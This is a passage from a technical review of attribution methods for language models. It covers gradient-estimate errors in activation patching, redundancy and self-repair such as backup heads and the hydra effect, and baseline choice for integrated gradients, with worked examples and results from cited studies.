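The median correction depends on a representative sample. When the researchers instead used the median error of the 256 neurons with the largest estimates, the remaining error nearly doubled on two of the three tasks. With a representative sample, the mean absolute error was 17% to 26% lower than when they used the same amount of time for exact patches alone. The reductions were 11% to 24% in Qwen3-14B and 14% to 18% in Qwen3-32B.

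This method cannot separate unmeasured neurons with equal scores in a flat map, because it moves all the unmeasured estimates by the same amount. A neuron with a large effect but a near-zero estimate would not be among the 192 with the largest estimates, and it would have a 1 in 224 chance of entering the sample of 64.

Errors that recur across prompts can be corrected separately for each component. Zhang and colleagues made 1,600 exact measurements on 50 prompts per task, then added each head's average error to its average estimate on new prompts. On factual completion, this reduced the error of the averages by 75% to 79% in two Qwen models. On sentences with two names in Qwen2.5-7B, it raised the error by 52%, probably because the procedure measured heads on the prompts where their estimates were largest, and the errors there were not typical.

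### Local and downstream sources of error

Zhang and Wang argue that most of the error comes from the network's response after the patched component, and that earlier fixes such as AtP\* fall short because they address only local nonlinearities. Their main evidence comes from neurons, which apply an activation function $f$ to an input $z$. They compared the curvature of $f$ with the curvature of the final output with respect to $z$. Across three model families, the output's curvature was 2 to 66 times as large as that of $f$, and the correlation between the two was only 0.04. Correcting estimates with $f''(z)$ alone produced errors above 750%.

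This comparison leaves out a factor. If $a = f(z)$ is the neuron's output, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{d^2m}{dz^2} = \frac{d^2m}{da^2}\,f'(z)^2 + \frac{dm}{da}\,f''(z)$$

The last term is the local contribution, which multiplies $f''(z)$ by the neuron's influence on the output, $dm/da$. Suppose two neurons both have $f''(z) = 0.5$, but $dm/da$ is 0.01 for one and −2 for the other. Their local contributions are 0.005 and −1. Influence varies widely between neurons, so the correlation could be close to zero even if all of the curvature were local.

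In another of their results, however, most of the error for the neurons tested came from the patched component itself. Patching a neuron before its activation function $f$ has exactly the same effect as patching its output, because $z$ affects the rest of the network only through $f$. Any difference between the two gradient estimates must therefore come from $f$. The median error was 35.4% before the activation function and 6.2% after it in Pythia-2.8B, and 35.2% and 4.3% in Pythia-410M.

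The downstream explanation fits attention heads better. The experiments patched each head's output, which comes after the head's own softmax, so any error in the estimate must arise later in the network. In GPT-2, the estimated limit on how fast the curvature changes also fell from 0.065 in the first layer to 0.0001 in the last, where little of the network remains to make the response nonlinear.

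This also affects the comparison with AtP\*. On attention heads in Pythia-410M, Zhang and Wang found that AtP\* reduced the error by 34%, while the curvature correction reduced it by 77%. But the main correction in AtP\* recomputes a head's softmax for patches to queries and keys, so it cannot improve the estimate for a patch made after the softmax. They also wrote their own version of AtP\*, which they say linearises the softmax, while the original recomputes it exactly.

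For a key, we can separate the two sources of error by comparing the plain gradient estimate, the estimate with an exact softmax, and the measured effect of a real patch. The difference between the first two is the local error, and the difference between the last two is the downstream error. In the two-position example, all of the error is local because the rest of the network responds linearly. On the Barcelona prompt, much of the error was probably local too, because the exact softmax accounted for most of the reduction in missed attention components.

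## Low or equal scores when several tokens carry the same information

A token that matters can correctly receive a near-zero score. If the model can identify the landmark from either "Eiffel" or "Tower", it still predicts "Paris" when only one of them is corrupted. Exact patching therefore gives each token a score of zero, and corrections to a gradient estimate should not raise that score.

The table below covers three ways of combining two inputs. In all three, the output is 1 when both inputs are present and 0 when neither is.

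| Rule | Output with one input | Effect of removing one | Effect of supplying one alone | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 1 | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| AND | 0 | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| Average | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |

The Shapley value averages over the orders in which the inputs can be added, so with two inputs it is the mean of the two previous columns. It is one half in every row, although the inputs are interchangeable in the first, both necessary in the second and independent in the third. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero also gives one half for the smooth versions of these rules, $x_1+x_2-x_1x_2$, $x_1x_2$ and $(x_1+x_2)/2$. Both methods' scores satisfy completeness, so you can't tell which rule applies by checking their sum.

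*Do Explanations Explain?* (Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues, 2022) built the OR case in an image classifier by optimising two image patches so that either one alone produced the same output as both. The paper argued that a good method should credit both patches. Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the smallest region that preserves the prediction, tended to pick one patch and ignore the other. Guided backpropagation did best, with a correlation of 0.70 between the two patches' scores. But when one patch had no effect on the output, guided backpropagation still credited it, scoring 0.70 on a measure where 0 is ideal. Its scores for the redundant patches were probably similar because it highlights nearly everything in the image.

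### Attention to positions with the same value

Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, found the same kind of redundancy inside single attention heads. Let $z_j$ be a head's match score for position $j$, $s_j$ its attention weight, and $g_j = \partial m/\partial s_j$ the sensitivity of the output measure to that weight. In this notation, the general softmax gradient is the weight times the gap between $g_j$ and the weighted average of all the sensitivities:

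$$\frac{\partial m}{\partial z_j} = s_j\Big(g_j - \sum_k s_k g_k\Big)$$

Because the weights sum to one, this is the same as

$$\frac{\partial m}{\partial z_j} = s_j\sum_{k\neq j} s_k\,(g_j-g_k)$$

A term is close to zero when $s_k$ is close to zero or when $g_j$ equals $g_k$. So if all the positions with substantial weight contain the same value, every term is small, and the gradient is close to zero even if the head's output depends entirely on those positions.

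In an example from Edin and colleagues, an attention head gives three positions weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Their values are 1, 1 and 0, so the head's output is 1. Removing the first match score moves all the weight to the second position, and the output is still 1. Removing the first two scores moves the weight to the third position, and the output falls to 0. They call this attention self-repair.

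The softmax is most sensitive at a weight of 0.5, so saturation doesn't explain the zero score. Recomputing the softmax exactly, as AtP\* does, also gives zero. The first weight falls by 0.5 and the second rises by 0.5, and because the two values are equal, the changes cancel, so zero is the correct score for a patch to one key.

### Gradient Interaction Modifications

Edin and colleagues instead estimate the joint effect by recomputing the softmax at a higher temperature during the backward pass, leaving the forward pass unchanged. They divide every match score by 2 before taking exponentials, which spreads the weight over more positions. Positions with different values then have more influence on the gradient, so it no longer vanishes.

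Suppose that the match scores in the example are 5, 5 and 0. The weights are then about 0.498, 0.498 and 0.003.

| Change | True fall in output | Plain gradient estimate | Estimate at temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First score from 5 to 0 | 0.003 | 0.008 | 0.095 |
| First two scores from 5 to 0 | 0.330 | 0.017 | 0.189 |

The higher temperature brings the joint estimate much closer to the truth but makes the estimate for a single score about 29 times too large. (An exact derivative at temperature 2 would also divide by 2, halving the last column.) Raising the temperature also increases gradients in saturated heads, so a score that rises with temperature doesn't prove redundancy. For example, with a gap of 10 between two match scores, the slope rises from 0.000045 to 0.0066.

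This change is one of three in their method, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM). Another treats the normalisation factor as a constant, and the third halves the gradient where the network multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input. For example, if $Q = 4x$ and $K = 5x$, the product at $x = 3$ is 180, but gradient times input gives 360 because it counts the effect of $x$ twice, once through $Q$ and once through $K$.

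Edin and colleagues looked for attention self-repair in real models by taking the top 1% of attention weights, ranked by $g_j s_j$. They kept cases where the head gave at least two positions a weight above 0.01, and counted a case as self-repair if the standard deviation of $g$ over those positions was below a tenth of its mean. Every input contained such cases, averaging 65 to 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset. They chose the thresholds only to get a countable set, and the counts don't show what share of important attention weights is affected.

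They then removed the two largest match scores in each of these cases, separately and together. In Llama-3.2 1B on a fact-checking dataset, removing both scores consistently had a larger effect than the sum of the separate effects. They were likely to find some difference because they had selected cases with similar sensitivities. But those sensitivities describe only tiny changes, so the test adds evidence that the redundancy persists when the scores are removed completely.

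GIM also did well on a public benchmark for finding circuits, the sets of connected components that produce a behaviour. One measure is how much of the model's performance circuits keep when they are built from the highest-scoring connections. Over 11 combinations of model and task, GIM averaged 2.13 on this measure, compared with 1.56 for the best version of integrated gradients and 0.93 for attribution patching applied to connections. On a second measure, which uses the absolute sizes of the scores, GIM was comparable to integrated gradients. Edin and colleagues suggest that GIM's lead on the first measure may come from separating helpful connections from harmful ones.

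The benchmark result is weak evidence that attention self-repair matters much in practice. Edin and colleagues tested the three changes separately by scoring input tokens and measuring how much removing the top-scoring ones worsened the prediction. Averaged over 30 combinations of model and dataset, the full method scored 0.67. Without the higher temperature, the change that addresses self-repair, it still scored 0.66. It scored 0.55 without the constant normalisation factor and 0.36 without the halved gradients. Most of the improvement therefore came from the normalisation factor and the halved gradients, at least for input tokens.

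Edin and colleagues also point out that whether to estimate the joint effect or a single effect depends on the question. Replacing the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum changes the keys at both landmark tokens, so their joint effect matters. The single effect is correct for measuring what happens when only one key changes. GIM assumes that all interacting match scores change together, which Edin and colleagues admit is naive.

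### Backup heads and the hydra effect

Whole components can also replace one another. In GPT-2 small, three heads called name movers copy the correct name in sentences with two names. When Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed all three in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. Eight other heads, which earlier researchers had identified as backups, raised their direct contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects. When they removed the name movers but held the backups at their original outputs, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57, so the change in the backups' outputs had been making up for part of the loss.

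*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) had found similar compensation between layers in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model. On 1,209 factual prompts, the researchers replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on other prompts. In some cases a later attention layer then did more to promote the model's top answer. Late feed-forward blocks, which often lower the logit of that answer, lowered it less. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The model was trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, so the compensation must have a cause other than dropout, the earlier explanation.

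McGrath and colleagues use two small models to show how an ablation score can be zero for different reasons. In both, a component produces $x = u$, a later one adds $f$, and the output is $x + f$. In the first model, $f = -x$, so the later component cancels $x$ and the output is always 0. In the second, the later component is a backup that adds nothing while $x$ is intact and adds $u$ when $x$ is removed, so the output is always $u$. Removing $x$ therefore has no effect on the output of either model.

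Rushing and Nanda (2024) studied single heads on general text in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*. They define self-repair as the difference between the change in the correct token's logit and the change in the head's direct contribution. If a head contributes 0.5 directly and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in several model families, mainly in later layers. It was usually partial and varied greatly between tokens, sometimes exceeding the head's original contribution.

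Part of the compensation came from normalisation. Removing a head usually shrinks the final residual-stream vector, and normalisation then enlarges everything that remains. If $S$ and $S'$ are the normalisation factors before and after removal, and $\Delta D$ is the change in the head's direct contribution, then

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta D$$

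If the logit is 15, the scale ratio is 1.02 and the lost contribution is 0.5, the logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. The 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the head's effect, even though no other component responds.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation contributes about 30%. They measured this as a share of the head's direct effect, but their summary calls it a share of self-repair. In the example with a direct effect of 0.5 and self-repair of 0.3, 30% of the direct effect would be 0.15, or half of the self-repair. They advise treating the number as a rough indication.

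The rest of the compensation came from later heads and neurons. In Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most, out of 11,008 in the last layer, made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. Many such neurons had been counteracting the head's output and did so less once the head was removed. The backup name movers in GPT-2 small also copy names in other kinds of text, so backup is not their only function.

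Redundant components can also have high gradient scores. In *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, Ye (2026) trained four-layer transformers to sort numbers and ranked their components by the size of the gradient with respect to their weights. Some components ranked much higher by gradient than by ablation. Removing one of these lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, while removing all of them together lowered it by 43.8 points. Ye's ratio of 14 compares the joint drop with the average drop for one component. But each model had about 3.5 such heads, so additive effects would have lowered accuracy by about 11 points, and the joint drop was about four times that. These gradients also measure sensitivity to changes in the weights, not how much an activation contributes to one output.

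### Counterweights in the intact model

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that most of what looks like compensation is an existing opposition being released. They asked four language models whether factual statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the total effect on the answer. They moved these neurons gradually from their value on one statement towards their value on a matching statement with the opposite answer, on a scale from $\lambda = 1$ (unchanged) to $\lambda = -1$ (fully swapped). They then measured the contribution of later neurons and other directions in the weights at each step. For most of these, a straight line fitted well:

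$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

A negative $\gamma$ means the later unit counteracts the main neurons. One neuron in Gemma-2-9B-it contributed −2.1 to the answer in the intact model, and its contribution rose to +3.9 as the researchers weakened and then reversed the main signal. Of 81 directions that the main neurons could influence, 52 had a reliably negative slope and 16 a reliably positive one. Lines fitted at three values of $\lambda$ predicted the response at values between them, with $R^2$ from 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model.

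The straight line is evidence against a switch that turns on only after a component fails, but it doesn't rule out units that contribute nothing in the intact model. A unit with an intercept of 2 and a slope of −2 contributes 0 at $\lambda = 1$, 2 at $\lambda = 0$ and 4 at $\lambda = -1$. It would look irrelevant in the intact model and important after an ablation, even though its response follows the same line throughout.

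Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked to normalisation, far below Rushing and Nanda's figure. The two results are compatible because replacing a neuron's value with one from a matching statement doesn't necessarily shrink the residual stream, while removing a head usually does. The main experiment covers only one type of question, and the researchers chose directions whose output weights clearly favoured or suppressed words related to truth. On the sentences with two names, seven of the ten testable heads followed the line, all with negative slopes.

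If they are right, an ablation score depends on how far the intervention moves the component, and common methods don't control this. Setting a neuron to zero gives

$$\lambda = \frac{2\bar a}{\Delta}$$

where $\bar a$ is the average of its values on the two matching statements and $\Delta$ is the second value minus the first. With values of 4 and 2, this is −3, three times as far in the reversed direction as a full swap. With values of 2 and −2, it is 0, which removes the signal exactly. The same ablation can therefore release different amounts of compensation on different prompts, and averaging the scores hides this.

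### Rankings of correlated features

Redundancy also causes trouble when researchers compare several trained models. If two input features are strongly correlated, one training run may rely mainly on the first and another on the second. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking of such features can have all three of these properties:

- Faithful: whenever a model gives one feature a higher score than another, the ranking puts that feature first.
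- Stable: the same ranking applies to every model.
- Complete: the ranking puts every pair of features in order, with no ties.

They note that their use of "complete" is unrelated to the sum rule called completeness. Two tokens can satisfy that rule with equal scores, such as 4 and 4.

The proof assumes that two models rank a pair of features in opposite orders. For example, a lending model might give income a score of 6 and the debt-to-income ratio a score of 2, and a retrained model might reverse those scores. A complete ranking has to put one feature first, and a stable ranking has to put the same feature first for both models. If that feature is income, the ranking is unfaithful to the retrained model. Correlation between the features isn't enough to cause this contradiction, because all the models might still agree on which feature matters more. Opposite orders are provably unavoidable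 if the features play symmetric roles in the data and the training procedure has no built-in preference between them.

Their solution is to average the scores over independently trained models, and they recommend using at least 25. In the lending example, averaging the two models' scores would give both features a 4. These equal scores accurately summarize the two models together but don't describe either one. Averaging attribution maps over training runs could therefore produce a flat map even when each model's own map has a clear peak.

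The theorem doesn't explain a flat map from one fixed model. All of that model's features can be ranked faithfully, because the ranking doesn't have to apply to any other model.

### Joint interventions that expose redundancy

Removing one component at a time can't separate a redundant component from an irrelevant one. Gong and colleagues prove a stronger result for backups. A perfectly dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activation, the same gradient and the same ablation effect in the intact model, so no score based only on those quantities can separate them. Two further interventions can, although the first one misses dormant backups:

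| Intervention on the component | One of two redundant tokens | Dormant backup | Irrelevant component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove it alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Restore its clean activation in a corrupted run | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Remove it after removing the other carrier | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Restoration fails for a backup component that writes nothing in the clean run, because its clean activation contains no information to restore. Removing the main component first activates the backup, so removing the backup then has an effect.

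Gong and colleagues based a search method, CoAx, on the last row. For each head, they measure how much removing it changes the model's predictions, once with the main components in place and once without them. The score is the second effect minus the first. With the three name movers as the main components, CoAx ranked a documented backup head above another head chosen at random 94.1% of the time. The best score from the intact model reached 66.5%, and the second effect alone reached 75.8%. A gradient-based version of the same comparison reached 93.8%.

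Only eight of the 141 heads were backups, so a high figure of this kind can still leave false positives near the top of the list. CoAx had an average precision of 0.56, where 1 would mean all eight came first. Some of the extra heads may be real backups that nobody had documented. With the name movers gone, holding CoAx's top eight heads at their original outputs removed 0.90 of the logit difference, compared with 0.57 for the eight documented backups. The evidence is weaker outside this well-studied case. CoAx scores agreed with a direct measure of compensation in 11 of 12 tests, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

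CoAx also requires the researcher to know the main components in advance. Without that knowledge, the researcher has to test combinations of cells, and the number of combinations grows quickly with group size. A map of five tokens and twelve layers has 60 cells, 1,770 pairs and 34,220 groups of three. Testing only pairs can miss redundancy, because if three tokens each suffice for the answer, removing any two has no effect.

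In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) run a circuit search twice to avoid testing every combination. One search corrupts parts of a clean run, and the other restores parts of a corrupted run. Connections found only in the first search belong to AND relationships, those found only in the second belong to OR relationships, and those found in both contribute additively. The two searches need comparable cut-offs. If two tokens each contribute half of the output, a cut-off of 0.4 in the first search and 0.6 in the second would misclassify their additive relationship as an AND. Both searches could still miss a dormant backup.

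A large joint effect also needs a control, because removing several components may break the model. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those whose removal did about as much damage as removing the name movers. When they removed each of the 16 closest matches, CoAx ranked a documented backup above another head only 40% of the time, slightly worse than chance. Removing the heads chosen by CoAx changed predictions on unrelated text by 0.14 in KL divergence, compared with 0.47 for those chosen by their effect after removal alone, so the second set included more heads that the model needs for other purposes.

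## Integrated gradients and the choice of baseline in text models

Integrated gradients can detect a token's effect even when the output has levelled off around the input, because the method also measures gradients along the path from a baseline to the input. But if the baseline lies on the same plateau, the score is still zero. Choosing a baseline is hard in text models because no embedding clearly represents the absence of a word.

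### The formula and the proof of completeness

Let $F$ be the output, $x$ the input and $x'$ the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues define the score of input coordinate $i$ as

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the embeddings of all the tokens move together in a straight line from the baseline to the input. Each coordinate is one entry of one token's embedding, and a token's score is the sum over its entries. In practice, a sum over $m$ evenly spaced points replaces the integral:

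$$\text{IG}_i(x) \approx (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F\left(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x-x')\right)}{\partial x_i}$$

With one step, integrated gradients computes the gradient only at the input. Sarpong and Commey note that this version is as vulnerable to saturation as a plain gradient.

To prove completeness, let $g(\alpha) = F(x' + \alpha(x-x'))$ be the output along the path. By the chain rule,

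$$g'(\alpha) = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}$$

Integrating both sides gives

$$\sum_i \text{IG}_i(x) = \int_0^1 g'(\alpha)\,d\alpha = g(1) - g(0) = F(x) - F(x')$$

This is the fundamental theorem of line integrals, which states that integrating a gradient along a path gives the difference between the function's values at the two ends. It also holds for curved paths, provided each gradient multiplies the movement at its own point. The function must be continuous, but it can have isolated kinks along the path, such as a ReLU's.

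### One function, three baselines

For the saturated function $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$ at $x = 2$, where the gradient is 0, integrated gradients gives different scores depending on the baseline:

| Baseline | Output at baseline | Distance to input | Average slope | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1/3 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

All three scores satisfy completeness. The zero in the last row is correct because moving from 1.5 to 2 has no effect on the output. Completeness therefore rules out an all-zero map only when the outputs at the input and the baseline differ. If the outputs are equal, the scores must sum to zero, but each one can be large. For example, for $F = x_1 - x_2$ with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1), the scores are 1 and −1.

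A single token can also get a score of zero because it matches the baseline, which makes the factor $x_i - x'_i$ zero. *LIG* (2026), a method that applies integrated gradients inside each layer, uses a baseline that leaves a token's own state unchanged, so the token's contribution to itself is always zero. The method therefore calculates that contribution with a zero-vector baseline and rescales it. If the other tokens' scores total 6 with the zero vector and 3 with the original baseline, a self-contribution of 4 becomes 2.

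Equal nonzero scores can reflect a real property of a network. Sundararajan and colleagues found that several atoms in a molecule had identical scores in a chemistry network, although they were bonded to different atoms. The network's design did not fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms, so atoms of the same type with the same number of each kind of bond contributed identically.

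### Saturated parts of the path

Even when the baseline is well outside the plateau, much of the path may lie on the plateau. Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) studied this in image classifiers in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*. They split each path at the point where the output had made 90% of its total change. In the Inception-v3 network, that point was on average 28% of the way from the baseline to the image.

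By completeness, the scores from the rest of the path sum to only a tenth of the change in output. Yet their L2 norm was about 2.5 times that of the scores from the first part. The ratio was 1.8 in ResNet-50 and 1.7 in VGG-19.

Individual pixels can have large scores even when the output barely changes, because positive and negative contributions cancel. If one pixel contributes 5 and another −4.9, the output changes by only 0.1. A flat output means a zero gradient in a one-variable function, but in a network with many inputs it means only that the gradient has almost no component along the path. Saturation of this kind adds noise to a map instead of flattening it.

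The late part of the path dominated the final scores in Inception-v3. Scores from the late part had a cosine similarity of 0.88 with the complete scores, compared with 0.63 for the early part. But the early part ranked pixels better. Miglani and colleagues measured this by the area between two output curves, one for removing the lowest-ranked pixels first and one for removing the highest-ranked pixels first. The area was 0.28 for the early part, 0.16 for the late part and 0.25 for the complete path. These results are for image models and don't show how large the problem is in transformers that process text.

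Later methods try to reduce the influence of plateaus. Walker, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Integrated Decision Gradients*, multiply each gradient by $g'(\alpha)$, the rate at which the output is changing at that point. On ResNet-101, this lowered the score on a pixel-deletion test, where lower is better, from 0.181 to 0.108. They say their method preserves completeness, but its scores actually sum to

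$$\int_0^1 g'(\alpha)^2\,d\alpha$$

For the function above with a baseline of 0, $g'$ is 2 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the score is 2 although the output rises by only 1. (They also give the ordinary integrated-gradients score in this example as 2. The correct value is 1.)

Plateaus also occur when researchers score the connections between transformer components. In *EAP-GP*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested sentences with two names and found gradients near zero in the first and last fifths of the straight path between clean and corrupted activations. Their method instead uses gradient descent, moving the activation at each step in the direction that most quickly brings the model's output closer to its corrupted output. In tests on GPT-2 models, it improved the faithfulness of the resulting circuits by up to 17.7%.

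The flat fifths correctly contribute almost nothing to an exact integral, but they can distort an estimate that uses few steps. With five steps, the points are at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, and three of these lie in or at the edge of a flat stretch. The new method also multiplies the average gradient by the total difference between the two activations, instead of multiplying each gradient by its own step, so its scores don't have to satisfy completeness on a curved path.

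### Zero, padding and mask baselines

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that gives an output near zero and contains no information. For text, they use the all-zero embedding. It doesn't correspond to any word, but they argue that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings. Others use the padding token, which fills out short texts to a fixed length, or the mask token, which replaces hidden words in the training of models such as BERT.

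Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024), in *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, measured the output for texts made up entirely of mask or padding tokens:

| Baseline | 1 token | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask | 1.36 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Padding | 1.40 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 1.12 |

The model's output on the mask baseline is close to zero from 25 tokens onward, while its output on the padding baseline never is. For a single token, both are far from zero. These outputs affect the sum of the scores in every map. If a 100-token text has an output of 1.5, its scores sum to 1.43 with the mask baseline but only 0.38 with the padding baseline. A 100-token text with an output of 1.12 would have scores that sum to zero with the padding baseline.

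Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, compared the two baselines on film-review datasets. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the model's output when the highest-scoring tokens are missing, here the top 20%. Higher values mean that the scores identified tokens the model relies on. The results for integrated gradients were:

| Model | SST2, padding | SST2, mask | IMDb, padding | IMDb, mask |
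|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 0.251 | 0.445 | 0.186 | 0.534 |
| RoBERTa | 0.227 | 0.405 | 0.169 | 0.441 |
| BERT | 0.235 | 0.345 | 0.117 | 0.302 |

The mask token was much better in every case. Enguehard suggests that the padding embedding is untrained and may happen to lie near a meaningful word. Sinha Roy and Kundu instead suggest that training may have changed the padding embedding so that it is no longer neutral. Neither comparison tests these explanations.

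The choice of baseline may also explain why paths that stay close to real words appear to do better. Points on a straight line between two embeddings can be far from any word, so Sinha Roy and Kundu replace each point with an adjusted version of a nearby word's embedding. With DistilBERT on SST2, their method scored 0.389 for comprehensiveness, compared with 0.248 for integrated gradients. But their method used the mask baseline, and 0.248 is almost exactly what Enguehard found for integrated gradients with a padding baseline. Enguehard found 0.445 with the mask baseline, so the straight path may do better when both methods use the same baseline.

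Enguehard's own method masks one word at a time and leaves the others in place. By completeness, a word's score before rescaling is

$$F(x) - F(x \text{ with word } i \text{ masked})$$

Two forward passes would give the same number without integration. The method therefore gives zero to each of two words when either alone is enough to produce the output, whereas ordinary integrated gradients can divide the credit between them.

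### Conflicting results on RoBERTa

*Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues, 2025) later compared four baselines on BERTAgent, a version of RoBERTa that rates how strongly a text expresses the pursuit of goals. The comparison used 300 steps and four collections of texts, with one test that removed high-scoring words and another that kept only those words. The zero, padding and mean-embedding baselines performed about equally well. The mask-token baseline was consistently worse on both tests, though the differences were small.

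The mask baseline nevertheless had the smallest numerical error, measured as the difference between the sum of the scores and the total that completeness requires. The zero baseline was slightly less accurate but gave outputs closer to zero, except for texts of about 10 to 20 tokens, where padding and the mean embedding came closer. Aghababaei and colleagues chose the zero baseline overall.

Their result doesn't refute Enguehard's, because the two studies used different fine-tuned versions of RoBERTa on different tasks. Fine-tuning can change how a model responds to a text full of masks. BERTAgent's output for such a text stayed roughly constant as the length increased, whereas the output fell sharply in Sinha Roy and Kundu's measurements. A baseline therefore needs to be tested on each model it is used with, even if it worked on another model with the same architecture.

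### Language models without a mask token

Most current language models predict the next token and are trained without mask tokens. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses the mask baseline for a model trained with masks, but argues that next-token models have no equivalent. Next-token models have not learned to treat a zero vector or a padding token as missing information. Enguehard recommends padding for models such as GPT-2, while Sinha Roy and Kundu suggest either padding or zero.

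In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu and colleagues compared a gradient-based score with a version integrated along a path from a zero baseline. They found that integration distorted the attribution map, and blamed the part of the path where the embeddings are unlike any the model was trained on.

Normalisation causes a further problem with a zero baseline. Many recent models apply RMSNorm to the token embedding before the first attention block. Apart from a learned scale, the result is

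$$\text{RMSNorm}(\alpha x) = \frac{\alpha x}{\sqrt{\alpha^2 r^2 + \varepsilon}}$$

where $r$ is the root mean square of the embedding's entries and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Unless $\alpha$ is very small, it cancels out. With $r = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$, the normalised vector reaches 89% of its full length by $\alpha = 0.02$, the first point in a 50-step calculation. The 50-step sum captures only about 23% of the vector's growth from zero to full length.

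The scores could therefore be too low across the whole map, although the exact integral satisfies completeness. BERT and RoBERTa are less prone to this problem because they add a position vector before the first normalisation, so a zero word embedding doesn't give a zero vector.

### Near-zero test scores on Qwen-2.5 1.5B

Edin and colleagues included integrated gradients in their tests of Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM). They ranked the tokens, replaced them with the whitespace embedding one after another, and averaged the fall in output as a share of the original output. Integrated gradients did very badly on one model:

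| Dataset | Average tokens | Integrated gradients, 1.5B | Gradient times input, 1.5B | Integrated gradients, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 1,184 | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| FEVER | 336 | 0.03 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| HateXplain | 314 | 0.00 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| Movie reviews | 930 | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| SciFact | 448 | 0.01 | 0.34 | 0.65 |
| Twitter | 78 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.67 |

Both models in the table are from the Qwen-2.5 family. On the other five models, from the Gemma and Llama families, integrated gradients scored between 0.20 and 0.70, so the near-zero results are not typical of the method. They also don't mean that the 1.5B model ignored its input, since replacing the tokens that GIM ranked highest gave scores from 0.51 to 0.83 on the same datasets.

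Comprehensiveness depends on the order of the tokens, so a value near zero doesn't show that the attribution scores were near zero. The reverse test suggests they may not have been flat. When Edin and colleagues replaced the lowest-ranked tokens first, the average fall was between 0.63 and 0.71. If all the scores had been equal and the ranking random, both tests should have given similar results. Integrated gradients seems to have ranked the most important tokens near the bottom, perhaps because it gave them large negative scores. Equal scores could also produce this difference if the software ordered tied tokens by position.

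The cause is unknown. GIM used the whitespace embedding as its reference. If integrated gradients did too, an all-zero map is unlikely, because completeness requires accurate scores to sum to the change in output when whitespace replaces the text, and the results for GIM suggest that this change is considerable. Too few integration steps or an unsuitable path could still have produced the wrong ranking.

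Text length may have contributed, since the only good result was on the shortest texts. But length alone can't explain the failure, because the 3B model did well on the longer datasets. Gradient times input also did better than integrated gradients on the 1.5B model in every row, which suggests a problem with the path or the baseline. Rerunning the test with more steps and another baseline would help separate these explanations.

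### Checking a map before interpreting it

The completeness gap measures how far the calculated scores are from the sum they should have:

$$\text{gap} = \left|\frac{\sum_i a_i - (F(x) - F(x'))}{F(x) - F(x')}\right|$$

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the error within 5%, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model. For the function above with a baseline of 0, 50 steps give a score of 0.96 and a gap of 4%. If the outputs at the input and the baseline are nearly equal, the percentage error has a tiny denominator, so the absolute error is more informative.

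A large completeness gap means that the calculation is inaccurate, but reducing the gap doesn't necessarily make the ranking more useful. With BERT on SST2, Enguehard raised the number of steps from 50 to 250, which reduced the absolute error from 0.304 to 0.055 but barely changed comprehensiveness, from 0.345 to 0.352. Aghababaei and colleagues likewise found that steps beyond 50 hardly affected their removal tests, although the completeness gap kept shrinking until about 300. Because errors in individual scores can cancel in the sum, it is safer to keep doubling the number of steps until the scores stop changing than to rely on the gap.

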